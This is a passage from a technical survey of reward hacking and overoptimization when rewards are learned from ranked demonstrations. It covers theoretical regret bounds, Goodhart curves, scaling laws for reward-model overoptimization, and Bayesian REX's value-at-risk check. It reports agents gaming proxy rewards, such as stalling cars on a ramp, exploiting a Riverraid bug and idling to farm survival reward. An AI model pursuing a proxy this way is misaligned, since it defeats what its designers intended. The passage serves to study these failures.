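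$$\big|\mathbf{E}_\pi[g] - \mathbf{E}_\mu[g]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{H\,C(\pi)\,\mathrm{Var}_\mu(g)}$$

where $C(\pi)$ is a coverage coefficient for the new policy. The variance of $g$ is in turn at most a constant times the excess preference loss, which is how much worse the learned reward fits the comparisons than the true reward does. Because of the square root, cutting the excess loss to a quarter only halves the bound.

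The bound depends on the variance of the error, not its size, so an error that is the same for every trajectory does no harm. A constant error per step is therefore harmless when all trajectories have the same length, but it causes the survival bias in full Atari games, where lengths vary.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study a simpler problem in which the learner makes one decision per situation and sees numerical rewards instead of rankings. They bound regret using the mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on the data and a coverage coefficient $C$, and show that a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$ is unavoidable. In the example with one bad state, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $C$ is 1,000, so $\sqrt{C\varepsilon} = \sqrt{100} = 10$, which equals the false gain per step.

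In the regret bound, $C_{\pi^*}$ is easier to control than $C_{\hat\pi}$. $C_{\pi^*}$ is small if the data include near-optimal play, but $C_{\hat\pi}$ depends on the learned policy, which is unknown until training ends, so a guarantee made in advance has to cover all policies. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) calls a guarantee that depends only on $C_{\pi^*}$ the gold standard for avoiding overoptimization. It notes that Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, needs coverage of all policies. Even a guarantee that depends only on $C_{\pi^*}$ would offer little here, because ranked demonstrations of mediocre play don't cover the best policy either.

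### Why nearly every imperfect reward is hackable

Skalse and colleagues take a different approach in their paper on the definition of reward hacking. They ask whether any pair of policies exists that the two rewards rank in opposite ways. Formally, $R^*$ and $\hat R$ are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J(\pi \mid R^*) < J(\pi' \mid R^*) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi \mid \hat R) > J(\pi' \mid \hat R)$$

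Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 point for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth twice as much. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice for each room is to clean it or not.

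That proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, one day in ten, gets a proxy reward of 0.1, while one that cleans only the kitchen, every day, gets 0. Their true rewards are 0.1 and 1, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

The main theorem generalizes this. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and a set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. If each reward gives different returns to at least two policies in the set, the rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically.

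The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights are the policy's *visit counts*, the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Each return is therefore a linear function of the visit counts, like the height of a tilted plane. If two planes tilt in different directions, some direction goes up on one and down on the other. A small enough step in any direction from a point in an open set stays inside the set, so the set must contain two policies that the two rewards rank in opposite ways. Considering only policies that nearly maximize the learned reward does not help, because that set contains an open set too.

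For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward there is another, neither constant nor equivalent to it, that is unhackable with respect to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. If they do, every non-constant reward ranks the policies in one of two opposite orders, so two such rewards that disagree about any pair of policies disagree about every pair with different visit counts.

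The theorem does not measure how much true reward a policy can lose or how likely training is to find the bad pair. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict because it counts complex behavior that has a high true reward and a low learned reward, even though an optimizer is unlikely to find such behavior and it would do little harm. They suggest ignoring small disagreements, or weighting each one by the chance that training encounters it.

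### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Whether low error protects the policy depends on the order in which training finds policies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same space of visit counts to explain why optimizing a proxy often helps before it hurts. With finitely many states and actions, the visit counts of all possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides. The paper treats training as *steepest ascent*, which always moves in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest. It measures how far the learned reward is from the true one by the angle $\theta$ between them, after removing the parts of each reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies.

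If the angle is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the shape, the true reward rises at first. Eventually the path hits a side of the shape and follows it in whichever direction still raises the learned reward. That direction may lower the true reward.

Suppose a robot arm's policies differ only in the arm's average closeness to a target, $y$, and its average speed, $x$. Closeness can reach 1 and speed can reach 3. The true reward is $2y - x$, but the learned reward is $2y + x$ because faster arms happened to do better in the data. The angle between the two rewards' weight vectors is about 53 degrees.

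| Point on the path | Closeness $y$ | Speed $x$ | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closeness reaches its limit | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Speed reaches its limit | 1 | 3 | 5 | −1 |

Karwowski and colleagues prove when a step from policy $\pi_A$ to policy $\pi_B$ is risky. Write $\eta$ for the visit counts of a policy. Some true reward within angle $\theta$ of the learned one gets worse on this step if and only if

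$$\frac{J(\pi_B \mid \hat R) - J(\pi_A \mid \hat R)}{\lVert \eta_B - \eta_A \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert \hat R \rVert$$

The left side is the learned reward gained per unit of distance. When it is small, the step makes a wide angle with the learned reward. A true reward tilted another $\theta$ away from the step can then be more than 90 degrees from the step. Along a path of steepest ascent the left side never increases, so a designer who knows $\theta$ can stop when it drops below the threshold. In the arm example, the threshold is about 1.79. The first part of the path gains 2.24 of learned reward per unit of distance and the second gains 1, so the rule stops training at the corner, where the true reward is highest.

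This caution may miss further gains in the true reward. If the true reward were $y + 2x$, which is only 37 degrees from the learned reward, it would have grown from 2 to 7 after the corner. In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, early stopping always prevented the true reward from falling but lost between 10% and 44% of it on average, depending on the type of environment.

They also bound the regret of the policies along the path. The bound is the largest distance between any two policies' visit counts, minus $\cos\theta$ times the distance training has covered. The proof assumes that every unit of distance raises the true reward by $\cos\theta$, which is true only until the path first turns. The arm example violates the bound. With both rewards scaled to length 1, the final policy's regret is 1.34, but the formula allows at most 1.26. The result therefore needs a further condition,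 and it doesn't limit the loss while the true reward is falling.

### Which assumptions ranked play satisfies

Some of the assumptions hold for T-REX. An Atari emulator has finite memory and therefore finitely many states, and the main runs ranked whole recordings without errors. Others fail:

| Result | Assumption | Ranked Atari play |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution-ratio bound | The data cover every state that the policy visits | Fails, since the policy is supposed to go beyond 12 mediocre recordings |
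| *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* | All trajectories have the same length | Holds within each pair of clips, fails for the games that PPO plays |
| Skalse and colleagues | The policies contain an open set | Fails for a network with far fewer weights than the game has states |
| Karwowski and colleagues | The designer knows a limit on the angle | Fails, since 12 ranked recordings don't reveal the angle |

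The failure in the third row offers little protection. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that two returns rank some pair of policies in opposite orders whenever a small change to a policy would raise one return and lower the other. The same calculation applies to a network's weights. Unless the two returns change in proportion for every small adjustment of the weights, some adjustment raises the learned return and lowers the true one. The other three rows concern guarantees that no longer hold without their assumptions.

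*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent does worse than an uninformed policy when it maximizes a proxy, unless the proxy is specified with an astronomical number of bits. A complete ranking of 12 recordings contains at most $\log_2 12!$, or about 29, bits. The recordings contain further information, since the agent that made them was learning to score, but the total is still less than the theorem requires. The paper also proves that a proxy specified with few bits can still help an agent whose capabilities are limited enough.

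*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a proxy reward using preferences between trajectories. Under the paper's assumptions, the best policy for the corrected reward provably earns at least as much true return as a chosen reference policy, which rules out hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it. T-REX has no such correction step.

### How typical the worst case is

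These bounds describe the most harmful error consistent with the data, and a neural network's errors may be much less harmful. T-REX outscored its best demonstration in seven of eight games, although no theorem guaranteed that it would. In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of about 30,400 cases. Those cases used small artificial environments and proxies made by blending the true reward with a random one, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens with rewards learned from rankings.

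Optimization, though, does not sample errors at random. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, analyze a planner that simulates many variations of a plan at each step and gives more weight to those with a higher learned return. Let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the learned return's error across the plans, and let $w$ be the factor by which the planner multiplies a plan's original weight. They prove that the true gain from reweighting differs from the gain that the learned reward predicts by at most

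$$\sigma_e\, s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\mathbf{E}\big[(w-1)^2\big]}$$

where the expectation is over the original plans. The gap reaches this limit when the error is proportional to $w - 1$, the extra weight. An optimizer tends to produce this pattern by itself, because the weight depends on the learned return and the learned return includes the error. If all plans were equally good and the weights rose linearly with learned return, the match would be exact. Bakshi and Bose disclose that they used an AI model for the derivations, but the proof of this result takes two lines and is easy to check.

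Picking the best of 256 plans gives $s \approx 16$. If the learned returns are normally distributed, the chosen plan's learned return is typically only about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, so even a modest error could cancel that advantage. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for language models that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest learned reward. Its regret bound grows with the reward model's largest error.

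Bakshi and Bose also prove that a gain is guaranteed only when the learned and true returns correlate positively across the planner's own plans. If the reward is linear in known features, the number of comparisons sufficient for this guarantee grows in proportion to how much more the plans vary than the labeled data.

They then measured that correlation in simulated robot tasks. The planner used the true simulator, so errors in a learned model of the environment could not cause the failures. In a drawer-opening task, a reward learned from 500 comparisons had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its correlation with the true return over the planner's plans was 0.07. A reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, had a correlation of 0.08 with the true reward per step on the labeled data, but 0.66 over the plans. In 11 of 13 settings, the correlation over the plans predicted the initial effect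 of light search on the true return to within 6%. This correlation was unrelated to held-out accuracy.

In the drawer-opening task, a reward learned from one person's 300 comparisons reached a held-out accuracy of 0.97, but the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs when the planner searched hard. Without any search, the planner's starting policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs. In a window-opening task, searching harder improved the true return at every number of labels tested. The failure is therefore neither universal nor rare in these tasks, and the usual check of held-out accuracy did not show which tasks were at risk.

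The distribution of the error also matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies outcomes by what happens to the expected true value as one selects for ever higher values of the proxy. In related work summarized by *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selection keeps helping if extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the error. As extreme errors become more common, selection first stops helping and then does harm. It does harm in the example with one bad state, because the error of 10 is far larger than any true reward, which is at most 1.

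To show that worst-case bounds are too pessimistic for ranked Atari play, researchers would need the learned and true returns of every training run, including those omitted from a table that reports only the best of three. They would also need to measure the learned reward's error on states from the trained policies' own games. If both the average and the largest errors were low across many runs and games, that would be direct evidence that training rarely finds states where the reward is badly wrong. Even very high accuracy on more pairs from the original recordings would not be direct evidence of this.

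## Learned and true reward as optimization continues

Researchers measure learned and true reward at many points as they optimize harder, because a single final score can't show whether training was still improving a policy or had already begun to damage it. The curves often show *overoptimization*, in which further gains in learned reward no longer raise the true reward and may lower it. Most of the detailed curves come from language models, where the learned reward scores written answers instead of gameplay.

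### A large model in place of human judges

Measuring the true reward of a language model is expensive, because people would have to judge thousands of answers at every stage of optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They defined its score, the *gold reward*, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers from a policy, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.

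They optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each learned reward in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Reinforcement learning with PPO changes the policy itself. In both cases, the policy had already learned from human demonstrations, and the researchers measured the amount of optimization by the distance from that starting point:

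$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural), and the best of 60,000 gives about 10. In reinforcement learning, the divergence grows as training continues.

One test question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the one with the highest learned reward was a sponge, with a learned reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Of 100, it was a tornado, with a learned reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Of 30,000, it was a pothole, which scored well on both. The gold reward varies erratically like this on single questions, but its average over many questions rises smoothly and then falls.

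### Where the true reward peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted a different formula to each method. With the initial policy's average gold reward set to 0, they are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that each method and reward model has for itself. The team found the formulas by trial and error. They chose the first one using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested its predictions up to 60,000. The second has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right near the start of training.

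The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-$n$ this gives $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For reinforcement learning it gives $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold reward is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. (One caption in the paper lists $\alpha/(2\beta)$ as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak, not its height.) The paper plots its coefficients without listing them, so the values in this table are only illustrative:

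| Method | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | KL at which the whole gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.80 | 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.90 | 148 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.15 | 106 | 1.55 | 786 |

In the first row, the peak comes at about 150 answers. In the other two rows, which use the reinforcement learning formula, lowering $\beta$ by a quarter moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats, so a small error in the estimate of $\beta$ would badly misplace the peak.

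Gao and colleagues relate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to different kinds of error. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, each gain in learned reward raises the true reward by half as much on average, so the true reward never falls. Such noise lowers $\alpha$. They attribute the fall in true reward to answers unlike any in the training data, where the learned reward stops tracking the true one, and they expect this to account for most of $\beta$. Their example is a reward model that learns that longer answers are better, which stops being true beyond some length. The robot that moved its spoon past the patient's mouth exploited an error of the same form.

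### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Gold reward peaked higher with larger reward models. In reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every reward model size, while $\beta$ fell as the reward model grew. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep a language model near its starting point, but the penalty did not raise the gold reward reached at any given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though the team warns that this result may depend on their training settings.

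With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold reward, while training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. T-REX's 6,000 pairs of clips are therefore probably less useful than 6,000 independent comparisons would be, though the 2,000 threshold may not apply to Atari.

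*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a formula for the effect of data, for which Gao and colleagues could not find a clean one. The study used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, it recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached with up to 8,192 answers. With $M$ comparisons, this peak followed $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model. A formula with $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and one with $\sqrt{M}$ only 80.3%. The peak still grew slowly when random noise changed a third of the labels.

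The square root comes from a theoretical model in which the gain over the initial policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence the designer allows, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, and $p$ is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. If $p = 1$, the limit set by the data rises only 37% when the number of comparisons grows from 600 to 300,000. The designer should let $K$ grow with $\log M$, because faster growth risks overoptimization.

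This bound does not apply to ranked demonstrations. In its model, each answer's true reward is independent of the others, so comparisons give no information about answers that were not compared. T-REX instead assumes that a network trained on 12 mediocre games can recognize better play than any of them contains. Aouad and colleagues also experimented only with selecting and reweighting answers from a fixed policy, and they list policy training as future work.

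### Confirmations and exceptions since 2022

The basic pattern has held up in several other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, using another language model's judgments as the gold reward. The formula fit well, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the general shape. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025), the policy generates the movements of several agents instead of text. With half a ranking per training example, performance fell as the policy drifted from its starting point. More rankings improved performance at the same drift, but it still fell when the policy drifted further.

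*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured the effect of adding new comparisons between rounds of training. After one round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence, though a gap between learned and gold reward remained. The best approach was to train each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restart the policy from its original version.

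These gains are smaller than the formula suggests. Gao and colleagues worked out what would happen if a policy covered the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each and the same constants throughout:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

The peak of this curve is $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as high, so four rounds would quadruple the best possible gain. Wolf and colleagues found that gains diminished after the third round. The formula also assumes that each round continues from the last policy, which did worst in their experiments because policies that had overoptimized once did not recover. However, they ran every round at full length, whereas the formula divides one distance among the rounds.

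In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. At each step, a frozen judge model compared two new stories from the policy, and training favored the winner. A gold model with 32 billion parameters then rated the policies on an Elo scale. With one judge that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, the policy's gold rating climbed to 803, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. Judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model on held-out pairs more often than judges that gave only a verdict, but their policies reached a lower peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. An intermediate version of one judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

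In the same study, larger policies peaked earlier when the judge wrote out its reasoning. The policy with 4 billion parameters peaked at about step 320, and the one with 8 billion at about step 130. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher ratings. Gao and colleagues found that policy size did not affect where the peak occurred, but they located the peak by KL divergence, not by training step, so both results would fit if larger policies diverge faster per step.

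The gold model in these experiments is itself a neural network that a policy can exploit. In one of the runs with a high gold rating, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare the two groups of policies, it preferred the group with the higher gold ratings in only 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. The Atari score does not have this weakness because the game's rules define it exactly.

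True reward sometimes doesn't fall as optimization continues. When Raychev and colleagues varied how strongly training kept a policy close to its starting point, the gold rating was highest with the weakest constraint they tried. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline immediately, or decline and then improve. A learned reward that equals the true reward plus a constant is flawed but does no harm under best-of-$n$, which picks the same answers with either reward. In an Atari game, though, a constant added to every step can favor mere survival.

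### Hand-written rewards and sudden drops

The curves for language models bend gradually, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found sudden drops in true reward in some tasks. They wrote nine proxy rewards by hand for four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained increasingly capable agents, mainly by enlarging the policy network. The true reward eventually dropped for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it dropped abruptly at a certain network size.

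In one of the traffic tasks, cars join a highway from a ramp. The true goal is a short average commute, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car they controlled on the ramp, which let the many cars on the highway keep their speed. The proxy reward rose, but the average commute got much longer. This change would not have been predictable from the smaller networks' results.

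A proxy could cause this even when it correlated strongly with the true reward. For each network size, the researchers compared the two rewards over 30 runs of the trained policy, and the correlation was strongly positive in most cases. Only one of the traffic proxies had a negative correlation. But a positive correlation across one policy's runs does not show how a different policy would perform, and the larger networks learned quite different policies.

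Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies, is the closest of these environments to the T-REX experiments. One proxy rewarded the plane for surviving long and shooting little, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running, so they earned a high proxy reward without playing. A bias toward survival can therefore either help or ruin a policy in the same game.

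The other Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying. With longer training, the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell. The paper's summary lists both Riverraid proxies as harmless, probably because it covers network size and not training time. Pan and colleagues wrote these proxies to differ from the true rewards in known ways, so their experiments show how optimization exploits an error, not how often rewards learned from rankings contain such errors.

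### From language models to Atari

Nobody seems to have published a curve of learned and true reward over continued optimization for a reward learned from ranked demonstrations, in Atari or in simulated control. Ibarz and colleagues came closest with their frozen-reward runs, but most of their labels were comparisons between clips. Christiano and colleagues never froze the reward, though after 50 million frames they collected new labels at only about one eleventh of the starting rate.

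In their ranked-demonstration studies, Brown and colleagues trained each Atari policy for 50 million frames and, in the follow-up on automatically ranked demonstrations, each simulated-robot policy for 1 million steps. Each published score therefore measures performance at only one point in training. A policy that beat the best demonstration after 50 million frames may have played better after 20 million, or it may still have been improving.

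The language-model results cannot fill this gap directly, because the two settings differ in almost every respect that affects the curve:

| | Gao and colleagues | T-REX on Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | already trained on human demonstrations | untrained |
| Behavior the reward model learned from | answers from a policy like the one to be optimized | 12 games by another agent |
| Comparisons | 90,000 | 6,000 pairs of clips from 66 pairs of games |
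| True reward | a larger neural network | the game score |
| Aim | better answers | play beyond the best demonstration |

A language model starts in the middle of its reward model's training data, and developers usually stop optimization or penalize the model before it moves far from that data. An untrained Atari policy starts near the worst demonstrations, since those came from an agent early in its own training. If training succeeds, the policy improves through the range of the demonstrations and then surpasses the best of them. But it might instead find a way to survive without scoring before it learns to play well, and then the true reward would barely rise.

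Distance from the starting policy means little in Atari, and distance from the demonstrations would be a more useful measure. The KL divergence between two policies over a whole game is the sum of the expected divergences at each decision. In a game with 18 possible actions, such as Riverraid, a deterministic policy is $\log 18 \approx 2.9$ nats from a uniformly random policy at every decision. Over 1,000 decisions, this is about 2,900 nats, many times the distance at which the first-round policies of Wolf and colleagues fell below their starting point. The Atari policy can be that far from its start and still play exactly like the demonstrations.

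A KL penalty is also harder to use with T-REX. A designer could keep an Atari policy close to a copy of the demonstrator, but T-REX is meant to outperform the demonstrator, and a tight limit would prevent that. Stopping early requires some idea of when true reward peaks, and the designer of a real task cannot see the true reward. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues lost less true reward when the angle between the proxy and true rewards was small, but that angle is unknown for T-REX.

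Gao and colleagues' experiments show that the true reward can fall even when every label is correct, as the labels were in the main T-REX runs. They also suggest that a larger reward network and more varied comparisons would delay the fall, but they don't show when it would happen for a network trained on 12 games.

In some tasks, the true reward may keep rising for as long as the learned reward does. The Riverraid agents that survived longer kept earning points, and in HalfCheetah running faster is always better. The true reward is more likely to peak and then fall in Pong, where longer games indicate better play only up to a point.

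## Checking policies against many plausible rewards, and adding rankings

A designer who has only a ranking can't see when further training starts to lower the true reward. A single learned reward gives one predicted return per policy and doesn't show how much that prediction depends on details the ranking doesn't determine. Because Bayesian REX samples many rewards, Brown and colleagues could check whether a policy earned a high return under nearly all of them, without using the true reward.

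### Sampling rewards that fit the ranking

The method first trains a network to compress four screen frames into 64 numbers, the features $\phi(s)$. The network learns from the 12 demonstrations, using the T-REX ranking loss and four tasks that need no labels: inferring which action led from one state to the next, predicting the features of the next state, estimating how many steps separate two moments in a recording, and reconstructing the screen from the features. All of these tasks except reconstruction use a single layer to read the features, which encourages the network to store information in a form that a weighted sum can use.

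The team then froze the network and wrote the reward as $\hat r(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$, so only the 64 weights in $w$ remain uncertain. The learned return of a recording $\tau$ is $w^\top \Phi_\tau$, where $\Phi_\tau = \sum_{s \in \tau} \phi(s)$ is the sum of its features over all steps. The probability of the whole ranking under given weights is the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities of its 66 pairs:

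$$P(\text{ranking} \mid w) = \prod_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \frac{e^{w^\top \Phi_{\tau_j}}}{e^{w^\top \Phi_{\tau_i}} + e^{w^\top \Phi_{\tau_j}}}$$

The posterior is the probability distribution over weights given the ranking. Bayesian REX samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits more probable weights more often. The walk starts from a random weight vector of length 1. At each step, the program adds a little random noise to the current vector, rescales it to length 1, and divides the ranking's probability under the new vector by its probability under the old one. If the ratio is at least 1, the walk moves to the new vector. If the ratio is less than 1, the walk moves with a probability equal to the ratio and otherwise stays. The program records the current vector after every step, whether or not the walk moved.

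Each step is fast because the program computes the 12 summed feature vectors only once. Testing a new weight vector then takes 12 dot products of 64 terms each, without running the recordings through the network again. Generating 100,000 samples took about 5 minutes on a laptop without using its graphics processor. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has to solve a reinforcement learning problem for every reward it considers, which on Atari would take more than 10 hours per sample, or over a century for 100,000 samples.

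In the experiments, the team ran the walk for 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000, and kept every 20th of the rest, leaving 9,750 weight vectors.

### One policy, thousands of predicted returns

To evaluate a policy $\pi$, the team played 100 games with it, summed the features over each game, and averaged the sums to get $\Phi_\pi$. The policy's predicted return under a sampled reward with weights $w$ is $w^\top \Phi_\pi$. If the rows of a matrix $W$ hold the sampled weights, the product $W\Phi_\pi$ gives the predicted return under every sample, so evaluating a policy against thousands of rewards requires no more games than evaluating it against one.

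The *0.05-VaR* (value at risk) is the 5th percentile of these returns, here about the 488th lowest of 9,750. Brown and colleagues interpret it as a 95%-confidence lower bound on the policy's return. That confidence depends on the true reward being a weighted sum of the 64 features and on the ranking being accurate. The bound is in units of learned reward, not game points, so it is useful mainly for comparing policies.

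The table shows the bound for the weakest (A) and strongest (D) of the partly trained policies and for the No-Op policy. The fourth column is for a policy trained on a Bayesian REX reward, which was the most probable sample for Breakout and the mean of the samples for the other two games.

| Game | Policy A | Policy D | Trained on learned reward | No-Op |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7.9 | 31.5 | not reported | −1,557.1 |
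| Breakout | 0.5 | 6.2 | −370.2 | 1.0 |
| Enduro | 48.2 | 192.9 | 547.5 | −31.7 |
| Seaquest | 10.8 | 25.3 | not reported | 842.5 |
| Space Invaders | 20.6 | 63.8 | 171.7 | 3.8 |

Beam Rider is the clearest success for the bound. No-Op had the highest mean predicted return of the five policies, but its bound is far below policy A's. If No-Op's predicted returns were normally distributed, the gap between its mean and its bound would imply that about 46% of the sampled rewards gave it a negative return, despite the high mean. In Enduro and Space Invaders, the bound also ranks No-Op last, but so does the mean.

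In Breakout, the bound wrongly ranks No-Op, which never scores, above policy A, which averages 1.9 points. The policy with by far the highest true score, 401 points, also has by far the lowest bound.

The problem is worse in Seaquest, where No-Op's bound is 33 times as high as policy D's. Much of the gap comes from game length. Dividing each bound by the average number of steps gives 0.0084 for No-Op and 0.0112 for D. The same division puts No-Op below policies A to D in all five games, but it doesn't always fix the ranking. In Space Invaders, the human player who hid behind a barrier and scored nothing still has a higher bound per step than the one who shot two columns of aliens.

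The test of No-Op in Breakout was also favorable to the method. The run lasted 7,000 steps, compared with 99,994 in Beam Rider and Seaquest, and Brown and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the screen barely changes while the ball is out of play, each step adds about the same features, so the bound grows in proportion to the run's length. A run of 99,994 steps would then have had a bound of about 14, above policy D's 6.2.

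No-Op is a hand-written probe, but the policies that matter in practice come from training. In the 2,000-step test on Beam Rider, the policy trained on the true score had a bound of 19.5 and the one trained on the learned reward had a bound of 38.1, although the first scored more than three times as many points. The left-right exploit had the lowest bound, 10.2. Ranking the three by their means gives the same order.

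An earlier version of the method shows the same problem over full games. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) trained a Beam Rider policy on the mean of their sampled rewards. It scored 878.7, less than the best demonstration, but had a bound of 61.2, while Policy D scored 2,618.5 and had a bound of 9.6. Game length explains only part of the difference in bounds, because the weaker policy's bound per step was still more than twice Policy D's.

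### Why a good new strategy can look like an exploit

The bound depends on how much the sampled rewards differ about a policy. Let $\bar w$ be the average of the sampled weights and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which describes how widely the weights vary and which of them vary together. If the predicted returns are roughly normally distributed, then

$$\text{0.05-VaR} \approx \bar w^\top \Phi_\pi - 1.64\sqrt{\Phi_\pi^\top \Sigma\, \Phi_\pi}$$

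The second term is large when the policy's summed features are large in a direction that the rankings left undetermined.

In a simple example with two features, half of the sampled weight vectors are $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the other half are $(0.8, -0.6)$, because the demonstrations differed only in the first feature. A policy with summed features $(10, 0)$ has a return of 8 under every sample. A policy with $(10, 30)$ has a return of 26 under half of the samples and −10 under the rest, so its mean is also 8 but its bound is −10. These numbers are the same whether the second feature counts something good, such as bricks in the top rows, or something bad, such as steps spent idle. A third policy reaches $(100, 0)$ by raising the first feature without playing well. Its bound is 80, because every sample gives the first feature a weight of 0.8.

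The best Breakout policy resembles the second case. Brown and colleagues note that the best demonstration scored only 32, so none of the demonstrations used to fit the sampled rewards hit the top layers of bricks. The rankings don't rule out a reward for hitting only the lower layers. No-Op in Seaquest resembles the third case, since at least 95% of the sampled rewards gave a positive return for doing nothing.

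A low bound is therefore evidence that the policy does something the rankings give little information about, which may be a hack or an improvement. A high bound is weak evidence of safety, since all the sampled rewards can share an error. These limitations are especially serious for ranked demonstrations, because the aim is to outperform the demonstrations, and a policy that does so will often have unfamiliar features.

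The results also depend on how the features were trained. Brown and Niekum used the same 12 demonstrations for each game but trained the features with the ranking loss alone. In their Breakout results, No-Op had a bound of −134.9 and a policy that scored 419.7 had a bound of 75.7. Both results are the opposite of those from 2020. The two versions also used different weight scaling and different high-scoring policies, so the features may not be the only cause. Brown and Niekum found the sampled rewards less useful for ranking policies in some other games, and suspected that their features had overfitted to the rankings.

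### Human players, including one who only pretended

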